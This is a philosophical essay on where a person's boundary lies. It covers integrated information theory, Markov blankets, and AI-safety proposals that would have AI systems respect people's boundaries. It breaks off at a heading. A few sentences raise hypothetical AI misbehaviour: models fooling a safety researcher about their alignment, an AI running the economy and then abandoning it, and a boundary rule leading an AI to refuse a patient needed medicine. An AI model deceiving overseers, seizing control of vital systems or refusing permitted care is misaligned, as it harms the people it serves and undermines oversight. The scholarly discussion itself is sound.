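Even if everyone agreed on how to measure integrated information, we could still ask why only the maximum counts. The argument is that an experience is definite, so the system that has it must be a definite set of units. Some principle has to select that set, and the best one selects the most integrated candidate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that Tononi regards such steps as inferences to the best explanation, not as deductions.

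According to the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, the philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that the theory's axioms either are not self-evident or tell us too little about what a theory of consciousness should be like. He interprets exclusion as the claim that consciousness is never vague, which David Papineau and Michael Tye reject. Hedda Hassel Mørch replies that an axiom can be self-evident to someone who attends to her own experience, even if others reject it for theoretical reasons. She adds that successful predictions could support both the axiom and its corresponding postulate.

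Mørch's reply is reasonable as far as the axiom goes. When Ana looks at a wall, she may be able to tell that her experience includes this much and no more. But she can't tell by introspection which neurons are involved, or whether some of them also belong to another system with its own experience. Her experience would be just as definite if they did. According to *The Problem with Phi*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also found a significant flaw in extending the exclusiveness of consciousness beyond what we find in experience.

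Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, tries to fill the gap. He discusses an earlier version of IIT and focuses on its account of mechanisms, the parts of a conscious system, but his reasoning also bears on whole systems. The earlier version appealed to the principle that we should not multiply causes unnecessarily. Moon points out that we might still need at least two causes.

Moon suggests a different argument. Suppose that one mechanism contributes to Mary's visual experience in two ways, one that would produce red and one that would produce blue. If both contributions belong to the same experience, red and blue will be superimposed somewhere in her visual field, and the experience won't be definite. If they belong to two different experiences, those experiences share a physical basis, and he thinks they will then merge, as when someone with synaesthesia hears colours.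 So each mechanism can make only one contribution, and only the most integrated contribution leaves no causal work for the others.

The second half of this argument seems weak. In synaesthesia, one person's experience mixes colour and sound. It doesn't follow that two subjects would have mixed experiences just because they shared some neurons. If two overlapping systems could each have a definite experience, the axiom would be true and the exclusion postulate false.

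The rule could still be right. It avoids an enormous number of overlapping subjects, and a proponent can argue that no other rule does so as simply. But this is the same kind of reason people give for accepting a single cat on the mat. It doesn't come from the nature of experience, where the theory was supposed to begin.

### How a neighbour can end a subject

A set can also stop having the most integrated information because of a change outside it. In *Only consciousness truly exists?* (2024), Cea, Negro and Signorelli describe three units. A and B send signals to each other, and so do A and C. At first A and B are on and C is off. Then C is switched on and given a connection to itself, while A, B and the connections between them stay the same.

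| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.32 (complex) | 0.28 |
| After the change | 0.29 | 0.30 (complex) |

According to the exclusion postulate, A and B together were a conscious subject before the change. After it, that subject no longer exists, and A and C together are a new one. The value for A and B fell because C is a background condition for them, while the value for A and C rose to exceed it by 0.01, which is enough to make A and C the subject.

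Mørch had already raised a version of this problem in 2019. If consciousness is intrinsic, it seems that a change outside a conscious system shouldn't be able to remove its consciousness while the system itself stays the same. Proponents answer that they use "intrinsic" differently. They mean that an experience exists *for* the system that has it, which could be true even if the system has the experience only because no overlapping system is more integrated.

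This answer keeps the boundary objective. Whether a woman is the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there, but not on what anyone thinks. But we don't expect a toothache to stop because of a comparison like that. Suppose surgeons connected Ana's brain to Ben's with more and more fibres. At some point the joint system could become more integrated than either brain alone. The exclusion postulate would then imply that one subject had replaced two, although the last fibre might have barely changed how either of them behaved. One could say that Ana had expanded instead of ending, but the postulate only sets boundaries at a single moment and doesn't determine which later subject is the same as an earlier one.

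Cea and colleagues think the problem is worse for those who hold that only conscious entities exist. In their example, C alone has no integrated information, so at first it doesn't truly exist. Yet an experimenter can remove something that does truly exist by altering C. They also describe an engineer who wires three logic gates together on a circuit board. The finished circuit would have an integrated information of 0.42, so it would be a conscious entity. But the wires, the board and the separate gates presumably had none, so she would have made something real out of parts that existed only in her mind.

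One reply is that a wire consists of "ontological dust", many tiny entities that are each minimally conscious. Cea and colleagues object that integrated information measures what a cut would destroy, and these entities can't be cut if they have no parts. Cea and Signorelli add that the theorists have to use a different measure for a single unit, and that this measure doesn't meet all of the theory's requirements for consciousness. These objections are convincing against the claim that only conscious things exist, but they don't affect the more modest view that the maximum marks consciousness, because that view allows C and the wires to exist. The subject that ends when C changes is a problem for both views.

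### What experiments have tested

Researchers can't check the exclusion postulate by calculating integrated information for a brain. They would need the probabilities for every possible state, and values for every set of units, every way of cutting each set and every grain. Albantakis and colleagues say that a full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) presents larger systems that satisfy all the postulates, including exclusion. As far as its authors know, nobody had previously proved that any system satisfied exclusion, and researchers had relied on computer analyses.

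The best-known experiment tested a more indirect prediction. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared IIT with *global neuronal workspace theory*, which holds roughly that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Its authors include leading supporters of both theories, among them Tononi and the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene.

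*Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the test. Supporters of the two theories and a neutral group agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure. The researchers recorded 256 people's responses to stimuli, using functional MRI, magnetoencephalography (which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons) and electrodes inside the skull.

The results didn't fully support either theory's main prediction, and the researchers declined to name a winner. Workspace theorists expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a stimulus disappeared. The researchers didn't find it, although the same sites had responded strongly when the stimulus appeared. Supporters of IIT expected sustained synchronised activity within the cortex at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find either.

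The missing synchrony counts against IIT's account of where consciousness is located in the brain and how its substrate behaves, but it bears only slightly on exclusion. The researchers measured activity, not integrated information, and they didn't compare overlapping systems to see whether only one was conscious. Even if they had found the synchrony, the back of the cortex might still have been one of several overlapping conscious systems. Other studies have had some success using measures inspired by IIT to distinguish conscious from unconscious people, but this can also be explained without exclusion, since integration might matter for consciousness even if the maximum has no special status. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test both theories in non-human primates and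 mice.

A direct test of exclusion would need evidence about whether a runner-up, such as the network of six units with a value of 0.15, has an experience, and it is hard to see what that evidence could be. If a whole brain and a region inside it were both conscious, any spoken reports from them would come from the same mouth. Proponents of IIT also hold that two systems can behave identically while only one of them is conscious, so behaviour alone couldn't settle the question. They can reply that if the theory succeeds in every case we can check, we have reason to trust it in the others. That would support the theory as a whole, but it would support exclusion much less if a version of IIT without it made the same predictions.

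### Computers, and where Ana ends

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the difference between behaviour and consciousness with three small circuits, each of which opens a tollgate after receiving eight coins. All three give the same outputs and go through equivalent cycles of eight internal states. Two of them are single complexes with integrated information of 2. The third has integrated information of zero, because signals run from one of its units to the others but never back, and it splits into three separate complexes.

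Tononi and Boly conclude that a system without feedback could do whatever a conscious system with feedback can do, but could not be conscious as a whole. In their view, consciousness depends on how the hardware is connected, not on how intelligent the program is. They say that present-day computers may soon do everything we do without experiencing anything. If so, a program running on such a computer has no boundary of the kind IIT gives Ana, though the chips may contain many tiny complexes. This conclusion is only as secure as the postulates behind it, and anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on what a system does will reject it.

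Ana's own boundary would lie inside her skin and probably enclose only part of her brain. Tononi and his colleagues, whom Cea and Signorelli quote, say that a person's body is excluded because it contains the complex. Albantakis and colleagues think the main complex is mostly in the back of the cortex, where neurons with specialised roles form a dense lattice. They leave out the cerebellum, which has several times as many neurons as the cortex but is divided into weakly connected modules, and the loops that run from the cortex through deeper parts of the brain and back.

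The theory therefore selects none of the eight candidate boundaries around Ana, since each includes all her living tissue. It excludes her phone, pacemaker and gut bacteria, but also her heart, her hands and her aching tooth.

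## What statistical methods find: Markov blankets

Integrated information theory leaves Ana's heart outside her conscious self. But her heart is inside her in another sense, because most of what happens in the world can affect it only by way of her skin, lungs, gut or senses. A statistical concept makes this idea more exact. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside statistically independent of those outside. If z stands for the inside, s for the outside and b for the blanket, then

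p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b).

The inside and the outside can still be closely related. The equation means only that once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside, and vice versa.

### A chain of three variables

Suppose Ana's room is equally likely to be hot or cool. Her skin matches the room 90% of the time, and a signal in her brain matches her skin 90% of the time, with independent errors. The signal matches the room when neither step has an error or both do, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

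We start with one bit of uncertainty about the room, as with a fair coin. Learning the signal leaves an 18% chance of error, so the information that the signal gives about the room, called their *mutual information*, is

1 + 0.18 log₂ 0.18 + 0.82 log₂ 0.82 ≈ 0.32 bits.

If we know that Ana's skin is hot, the chance of a "hot" signal is 90% whatever the room is like. The room and the signal then share no further information, so her skin is a Markov blanket between them.

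Suppose we can't observe her skin directly and have only a thermometer taped to it, which is wrong 10% of the time. If the thermometer reads "hot", the chance of a "hot" signal is about 89% in a hot room but only 50% in a cool one. Once we know the reading, the room and the signal still share about 0.09 bits of information. A model that includes the thermometer reading in place of the skin therefore has no blanket between the room and the signal, even though the room, the skin and the brain are unchanged.

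The temperature of her skin can leave out details that matter, just as the thermometer reading can, because it is also a summary of an enormous number of moving molecules. So calling the skin the real blanket and the thermometer a poor guide to it doesn't solve the problem. Whether we find a blanket depends on which variables we include and how finely we describe them.

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for networks in which arrows show how variables depend on one another. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) adapt one of his examples in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket around "movement" consists of its causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the power surge). The blanket includes the surge because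 two independent causes can become dependent once we know their shared effect. If we know that the alarm rang, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

### Critch's approximate boundary

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wanted to define a living system's boundary in a way that could help people design AI systems that respect that boundary. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the state of the world into four parts. The *viscera* (V) are the system's interior, and the *environment* (E) is its surroundings. Between them are a *passive* boundary (P), which the environment mainly controls, and an *active* boundary (A), which the viscera mainly control. For Ana, P would include the state of her retinas and A would include the movements of her hands.

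Critch doesn't require a perfect blanket, and measures leakage in each direction. If a prime marks the next moment and I(X; Y | Z) is the mutual information between X and Y once we know Z, then

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(E′, P′; V | E, A, P).

Radiation that damages a cell deep in Ana's body without affecting her senses is infiltration. Light that reaches her brain through her eyes is not, because it passes through P. A brain scan is exfiltration, because it carries information out of her without any action on her part.

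Critch combines the leakage at different moments into one figure, but leaves open whether to use the average, the maximum or something else. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose 0.01 bits leak into Ana at each of 99 moments and 5 bits leak in at one more, perhaps during surgery. The average is about 0.06 bits, which makes her boundary look almost intact, but the maximum is 5 bits, which makes it look badly breached.

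He also requires the boundary and viscera to make decisions that keep the arrangement going. This excludes many uninteresting blankets, such as the one around a cubic metre of air, which does nothing to preserve itself. It probably doesn't exclude Ana-plus-phone, because Ana charges the phone and keeps it in a case.

Critch's variables describe the world in full detail, so an omitted variable can't cause leakage, as it did with the thermometer. But someone still has to divide that description into four parts, which Critch says needn't correspond to distinct regions of space. Many divisions will have some leakage, and his definition sets no maximum.

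Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, also treats separation as a matter of degree. He assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a local blanket separates inside from outside, relative to an observer and a scale of observation. He holds that where the number is 1, nothing inside can support inferences about the outside. This doesn't follow on the usual definition of a blanket, because Ana's skin was a perfect blanket in the example and the signal in her brain still carried 0.32 bits of information about the room.

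### Whether blankets are in the world or in the model

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has given Markov blankets a much larger role. His *free energy principle* holds, roughly, that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were trying to avoid surprising inputs. Friston and his colleagues use blankets to define what it means to stay distinct. Others have used them to argue about where minds and organisms end.

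In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that attract and repel one another over short distances. He recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, picked out the eight most densely connected and called them internal. He then found their Markov blanket by tracing their causes, their effects and the other causes of those effects. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane.

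Bruineberg and colleagues think this procedure mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. Friston had to choose the number of internal particles before he could find a blanket. He also left out the simulation's Newtonian forces when deciding which particles were connected, without explaining why. The particles interact only at short range, so it is not surprising that the blanket looked like a membrane.

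They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". In their view, authors often move from one to the other without noticing. For example, Micah Allen and Friston wrote in 2018 that a system's boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, and on the next page treated the two as the same thing. A model can have a property that the system it describes lacks, so we need an argument to infer a physical boundary from a statistical one.

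A doctor's test of the knee-jerk reflex shows why the difference matters. The spinal neurons that make the patient's leg kick can respond to the doctor's hammer or to a command from the brain. If we treat the command as internal, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are its effect, and the hammer, which is another cause of that effect. But nobody would say that the hammer is part of the patient's boundary. If we treat the spinal neurons as internal instead, the blanket includes the leg's movement and anything else that could move the leg, such as another person's kick. Either way, we have to choose what is inside before we can find the blanket.

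We could add more detail to the network, since the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. But then we have to decide where to stop. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Michael Anderson's remark that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the world next to the fingertip. Scientists usually pick the simplest network that fits their data, but which network that is depends on what they have measured. Someone with only brain scans, for example, can't model the firing of single neurons.

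A realist can reply that every scientific claim relies on some choice of variables, and that the choice need not be arbitrary. She can also deny that a general theory of agents must give each agent a single boundary. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks a blanket indicates some real boundary responsible for the statistical independence. He adds that such boundaries can change and that a system can have several at once. This seems a defensible kind of realism, but it doesn't privilege one boundary.

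Some critics go further than Bruineberg and colleagues. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they don't achieve what defenders of the free energy principle want them to. Spector and Graham (2022) point out that physicists who use free energy to study a gas already know which large-scale variables to use, such as temperature, whereas the free energy principle doesn't specify any. This is the thermometer problem again, and a realist who accepts several boundaries still has to solve it.

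### Loops, rebuilding and movement

Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, argue that Markov blankets are rare in living things. The idea comes from networks without loops or time, but organisms and their surroundings constantly affect each other. Suppose a hot afternoon warms the walls of Ana's room and also her skin, and through it the rest of her body. By evening her skin has cooled, but her body and the walls are still warm. Her skin's present temperature no longer makes the temperatures of her body and the walls independent, because both still reflect the afternoon's heat and her skin does not.

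In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) accept that a system whose parts interact only through a boundary generally won't have a blanket in its long-run statistics. They instead define blankets over whole histories. In the example, we would need to know Ana's skin temperature throughout the day, not just in the evening.

They say that the independence then follows because the inside and the outside never affect each other directly. This isn't enough in general, as the alarm shows. If a single boundary variable responds to both the inside and the outside, knowing that variable can make the two dependent. For example, if it switches on exactly when they differ, anyone who knows the boundary and the outside can work out the inside. Critch's division into passive and active parts avoids this if there is no leakage and the random influences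 on each part are independent, because no boundary variable then responds to both sides at once.

Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, objects that living things, unlike machines, continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. She concludes that organisms don't have stable Markov blankets, and neither does any model that captures what organisms need to exist. Beck and Ramstead reply to this kind of criticism that a blanket need not always consist of the same matter. A flame moving along a fuse has a front and a back, although different bits of fuse form them at each moment. This answers the worry that matter passes through the boundary, but it doesn't explain how an organism rebuilds its boundary. Nave could reasonably say that this rebuilding distinguishes Ana from a flame.

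Markov blankets also seem to have trouble with things that move. Suppose our variables describe small regions of a house, and Ana goes to the kitchen if she hears the kettle and to the front door if she hears the bell. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so it can't depend on which sound she hears. A blanket around both routes includes a lot of empty air, and a blanket around only one sometimes leaves Ana out. We could use variables that follow her around, such as the temperature of her skin, but then we seem to need to find Ana before we can draw her blanket.

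This argument doesn't show that moving agents lack blankets, because it assumes that a blanket must be made of the same variables as the underlying physical description. We can also define new variables as complicated functions of the old ones, such as Ana's skin temperature. We can know that her skin temperature and similar variables form a blanket without knowing where in the house she is. Part of the objection still holds, since something other than the definition of a blanket has to supply these functions. It may also be harder to say what causes what among such variables, and Critch needs causal direction to distinguish perception from action.

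### Finding blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead have written an algorithm that looks for moving Markov blankets in recordings of a system. At every moment it labels each observed element as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. An element can't pass from object to environment without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm also infers a few hidden variables that summarise what each group is doing, and lets the object and the environment influence each other only through the boundary.

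They add a rule for choosing among blankets because they think the definition is "too expansive to be of practical use". Every element has a blanket at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows very quickly with the number of elements. Following Occam's razor, they choose the labels that give the simplest adequate description of the whole system. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and kept the run with the best score.

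| System | Labelled as object | Labelled as boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | The moving balls, on either side | Balls that are briefly colliding |
| Newton's cradle, second most common result | The moving balls on one side | The stationary balls |
| Burning fuse | The flame | The front and back of the burning zone |
| Lorenz attractor | A moving point while it circles on the left | The same point while it crosses over |

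Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method that looks for fixed blankets found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm found two good divisions, which Beck and Ramstead say match the two ways people usually see the toy, as one pendulum or as two groups of balls that affect each other. This match is encouraging if the aim is to imitate human perception. But the stationary balls were the environment in one division and the boundary in the other.

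The fuse gave a more stable result. When the flame went out partway through one run, the algorithm stopped labelling anything as the object. In some other runs it labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these runs had worse scores. The Lorenz attractor is a set of equations for a point that loops chaotically around two centres. The algorithm labelled this single point as the object when it was on the left and as the environment when it was on the right, so the labels seem to distinguish phases of one thing's behaviour rather than separate things.

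The fourth system was a cloud of particles that formed something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: the early disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. It therefore counted the membrane as a new object once its behaviour changed. By the same rule, Ana might count as a different object when she falls asleep.

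This follows because Beck and Ramstead classify two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way in a given environment, whatever is inside them. Under integrated information theory, by contrast, two circuits with identical behaviour can differ in whether they are conscious.

To get these results, Beck and Ramstead chose what to record, how many objects to allow for and how many hidden variables to use, and they assumed that those variables change linearly. They say that their algorithm divides systems sensibly but can't be relied on for prediction. They also deny that its labels have metaphysical significance. On their account, a label is good if it helps an observer predict and compress data, much as Dennett says of real patterns.

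A simpler way to search for agents is to group variables that share a lot of information, then test whether each group has a blanket with only a small leak. If the test fails, the search is repeated with fewer groups. In simulations of simple controllers, this procedure merges agents that share resources, because they aren't independent enough to pass the test separately. It also misclassifies variables that rarely change, and it counts separate solar panels as one agent if they respond to the sun in the same way.

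The solar panels show the danger of relying on correlation. Two people who laugh at the same moments in a film would also share a lot of information, but an experimenter who covered one person's eyes would find that the other kept laughing. An unrecorded common cause can mislead the procedure in the same way. The result also depends on how much leakage one decides to tolerate.

### The blankets around Ana

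Suppose we agree on a set of variables for Ana and her surroundings. If we treat her pacemaker as outside her, her blanket includes the electrodes through which the device senses her heartbeat and sends its pulses. If we treat it as inside, the electrodes become part of her interior. If we also include her phone, its screen and antenna join the blanket. Her left kidney has a blanket too, and so does her household. Any set of variables has a blanket, if only because we can put every other variable into the blanket and leave nothing outside.

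Once we fix the variables and their probabilities, nobody's interests affect whether one set of variables makes two others independent. Such facts are objective in the same way as binding energies. But all eight candidate boundaries around Ana have blankets, so having one doesn't privilege any of them. To choose among them, we need a further rule, such as Beck and Ramstead's preference for simple descriptions or Critch's requirement that the system keep itself going.

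The natural rule of choosing the boundary with the least leakage gives odd results. A steel safe probably leaks less than Ana does, because it blocks radio waves that pass through her skin. Some pacemakers receive radio signals from a doctor's equipment, so including the device would let outside information reach Ana's interior without affecting her skin or senses. The rule would seem to favour leaving the pacemaker out. But we could count its antenna as part of her passive boundary, like her retinas, and the leak would disappear.

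## Whether rules that protect persons' boundaries need a theory of composition

If an AI system decided what it could alter based on whether the antenna of Ana's pacemaker is a leak in her boundary or one of her senses, the distinction would matter in practice. Some AI safety researchers have proposed rules that would require answers to questions like this.

### What the proposals ask of an AI system

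Chris Lakin's *Boundaries / Membranes* (2023) quotes Critch's informal definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a firewall and a national border. He says he doesn't just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm. National borders are conventional, but once guards enforce one, anyone can observe that less crosses it. So a separation that people created by agreement can still be measurable.

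*«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) presents boundaries as a concept missing from game theory and bargaining theory. Critch hopes they could help humans and AI systems coexist. In passages collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and expects the principles for respecting boundaries to be simple enough to apply across species and scales of organisation. If he is right, an AI system could respect Ana's boundary without first learning everything she wants.

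David Dalrymple ("davidad") had a related aim. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, he agrees that finding and protecting the important boundaries in the world would cover much of what "safety" should mean in AI safety. He wants to use boundaries to formalise injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. An AI system might predict people so well that it treated them like background characters in a game. Boundaries could help it identify people and treat them as players instead.

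Dalrymple didn't expect boundaries to cover everything. He agreed with Lakin that clean air and water would probably need separate rules, and he thought a boundary rule could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which grows inside a person's Markov blanket. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* describes a worse gap. An AI system could run the whole economy until people can no longer run it themselves, then stop maintaining it. Everyone might die without the system having crossed anyone's boundary. One reply is that breaking a promise to support people would be a kind of theft, but this helps only if the system made such a promise.

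Neither proposal has become a working safeguard for persons. Dalrymple used to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would check mathematically whether an AI system met a specification. His example specification limits the probability that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. The specification doesn't mention boundaries.

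ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists Dalrymple as a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann has taken over as its director. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann concentrates on tools that AI agents could use to prove software correct, starting with cybersecurity, and doesn't discuss persons' boundaries. She attributes this focus to AI advancing faster than the programme expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. Neither reason is an argument against boundary rules themselves.

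Dalrymple has also become more optimistic. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he suggests that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, rather than merely mirroring human values. Vals writes in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* that Dalrymple now thinks it unlikely that scaled-up language models would kill everyone. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he also no longer assumes AI developers could all agree to slow down. Ivan Vendrov thinks that either Dalrymple is right and technical alignment is basically solved, or the models have fooled someone who understands the risks better than almost anyone. If they have fooled him, a rule that doesn't rely on a model's good character is still worth having.

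Critch's proposal was less developed from the start. In 2024 Dalrymple thought Critch's "boundary protocols" would be better than his own approach if they worked, but he couldn't see how to fill in the mathematical details. The algorithms that search for Markov blankets also still need someone to choose the variables.

### One rule in five versions

A simplified rule would forbid altering what is inside a person's boundary except through channels the person controls. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation similarly, as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. An AI system that followed the rule could show Ana a picture but could not operate on her without her agreement.

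Each of the main positions can restate the rule, even though it seems to assume that there is a person who has a boundary and controls some channels. For each version, the table lists what the system must not alter except through the permitted channels, and whether this includes each of four things in or near Ana's body.

| Position | What the system must not alter | Heart | Pacemaker | Gut bacteria | Phone |
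|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilism | The simples arranged Ana-wise | Inside | Depends on what "Ana-wise" means | Depends on what "Ana-wise" means | Outside, on ordinary usage |
| Universalism | The parts of the fusion we call "Ana" | Inside | Depends on which fusion we choose | Depends on which fusion we choose | Outside, on ordinary usage |
| Organicism | The things whose activity constitutes Ana's life | Inside | Disputed | Partly inside | Outside |
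| Buddhist reductionism | The elements in the series we call "Ana" | Inside | Inside if it is useful to count it | Inside if it is useful to count them | Probably outside, but it depends on what is useful |
| Integrated information theory | The units of Ana's main complex | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

"Inside" is a loose description in some rows. The nihilist and the organicist both deny that there is a heart, but the simples they would protect include those arranged heartwise.

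The nihilist and the Buddhist reductionist must also restate what it means for Ana to control something. The nihilist can say that the simples arranged Ana-wise control a channel together, as they feel pain together. The Buddhist reductionist denies that anyone is ultimately in control, but can still say that Ana controls an operation if an intention to have it leads to a signature on a consent form, and both the intention and the signature belong to the series called "Ana".

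The version based on integrated information theory protects more than the table suggests. If an AI system stopped Ana's heart, her neurons would soon run out of oxygen, so the system would have altered her complex without her agreement. But if it painlessly removed her hand while she slept, her complex might change only when she woke and saw what had happened. Sight is one of her channels, so the rule might permit the removal. Someone who accepts the theory could avoid this result by protecting Ana's whole body, because a rule can protect something that isn't conscious.

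### The argument for neutrality

Suppose two engineers write the software for a surgical robot. One is a nihilist and the other is a universalist. They agree on where the robot may cut, which readings from its sensors mean that it should stop, and what counts as the patient's consent. They could write exactly the same code, even though one of them thinks there is no patient. This suggests a general argument:

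1. To follow the rule, a system needs a description of which matter or variables to protect, and of which channels count as the person's.
2. Such a description doesn't need to say whether the matter composes anything.
3. Each position on composition can supply or accept such a description.
4. So people can adopt the rule without agreeing about composition.

Disagreement about which description to use is disagreement about what to protect, and people who agree about composition can have it too. Two universalists can disagree about whether to include the pacemaker, while a nihilist and an organicist can agree to include it. The argument therefore holds even if people with different positions in the table may give different descriptions. It requires only that no position prevents anyone from accepting a good description.

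Despite this argument, the facts that defenders of these positions discuss may still be relevant. The engineers need to know which tissues keep a patient alive, and an organicist may have thought about this more carefully than a nihilist. But the nihilist can use the same facts about circulation and metabolism without believing that these processes make the tissues compose an object.

### Devices, pregnancy and shared brains

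Suppose an AI system that services medical devices can change the settings of Ana's pacemaker by radio. If the pacemaker is inside her boundary, the system needs her agreement to change it. If the pacemaker is outside, the system still needs her agreement to change how it stimulates her heart, because her heart is inside. Whether the pacemaker is inside her boundary therefore matters only for changes that don't affect her tissue, such as deleting its recordings of her heartbeat.

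The phone gets less of this indirect protection. If the system secretly edits a note listing Ana's medicine doses, the false number reaches her through her eyes. So if the phone is outside her boundary, the rule permits the edit. We could count the phone as part of Ana, but a rule against deception would address the problem more directly and also cover notes on paper. A commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue suggests that we could choose some boundaries, such as property boundaries, to fit existing laws and customs.

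Pregnancy is a harder case, and the dispute over whether a foetus is part of its mother or merely inside her does little to settle how the rule applies. If the foetus is a person, the rule protects it either way, and any drug that crosses the placenta alters it through a channel it doesn't control, so an AI system might refuse to give Ana a medicine she needs. If the foetus isn't a person, the rule protects it only as part of Ana, or because the system can't reach it without going through her body. The commenter suggests that when a foetus gets its own boundary may depend on people's preferences. Someone who thinks the foetus has rights will reject that, but she can't get the answer from a theory of parts and wholes either.

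In some cases the positions do recommend different actions. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains and reportedly share some sensations. Imagine that Ana and Ben are joined by a much denser bridge, so dense that integrated information theory implies there is only one subject. An organicist still counts two lives. An AI system asks whether it may erase a memory stored on Ana's side. Ben's mouth says yes and Ana's says no. An organicist would conclude that Ana has refused. An integrated information theorist would conclude that one subject has given two answers, and the theory doesn't imply which answer is that subject's decision.

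Divided brains create the reverse problem. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and afterwards a patient's hands occasionally work against each other. If each half formed its own complex, integrated information theory would imply two subjects in one living body. In both cases, a cautious designer could have the system treat a refusal from either side as a refusal. Supporters of both theories could accept this policy, though it would be a bad one if one side kept refusing treatment that both needed to survive.

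### Counting victims

A simple prohibition doesn't require anyone to count victims. If a system may not alter any of the million overlapping candidates for Ana, the rule forbids the same actions whether one of them is a person or all of them are.

Counting violations matters once a system has to make trade-offs. The commenter who raised the problem of the AI-run economy also points out that killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated his boundary but could have been right. Someone replies that the theory might need to minimise the total number of violations, but dislikes how close this comes to utilitarianism. A universalist who counted every overlapping candidate would then get absurd totals.

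Dalrymple's example of a specification mostly avoids this problem, because it limits the probability that *someone* comes to harm. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring Ana, and that an injury to her would injure all 1,048,576 candidates. The probability that someone is injured is still 10⁻⁹. The expected number of victims is

10⁻⁹ × 1,048,576 ≈ 0.001,

which is about a million times higher than if she counted once. A designer who wants to limit expected victims therefore needs a way of counting, such as ignoring candidates that overlap almost completely. The nihilist needs one too.

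### Whether an artificial agent has a boundary

Critch's principles are meant to apply across different kinds of system, so they might protect AI agents. But it isn't clear what the boundary of an agent based on a language model would surround. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2025) considers several candidates for what a user is talking to, including the model, a running instance of it and the thread of a conversation, and leans towards the thread. In *AI Consciousness*, Jonathan Birch (2025) warns that users' sense of one companion being present throughout a conversation may be an illusion, since successive steps may run in different data centres.

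Suppose a company runs one model on three servers, which handle a thousand conversations between them. If the agent is the model, there is one boundary, around the numbers the model learned in training. If each running copy is an agent, there are three boundaries. If each conversation is an agent, there are a thousand. Deleting the record of one conversation would leave the model intact but destroy one of the thousand conversational agents. Retraining the model might alter all of them.

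An organicist would say that none of these agents exists, because nothing on the servers is alive, but could still write a specification that protected a particular file or record. A conversation is easier to describe in Buddhist terms, as a causal series that people call by one name because doing so is useful. If integrated information theory is right, neither the model, the instance, nor the conversation is a complex.

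It is harder to say which channels the agent controls. Ana can look away from a screen or refuse an operation, but a user's message normally goes straight into the record from which the model produces its next reply, so the agent's senses are hard to separate from its interior. If the record is inside the boundary, sending a message might violate the rule. If incoming messages are instead a permitted channel, the rule would allow someone to change the agent completely by writing to it. None of the five positions on composition gives a designer a reason to prefer one of these descriptions.

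### If the boundary is conventional

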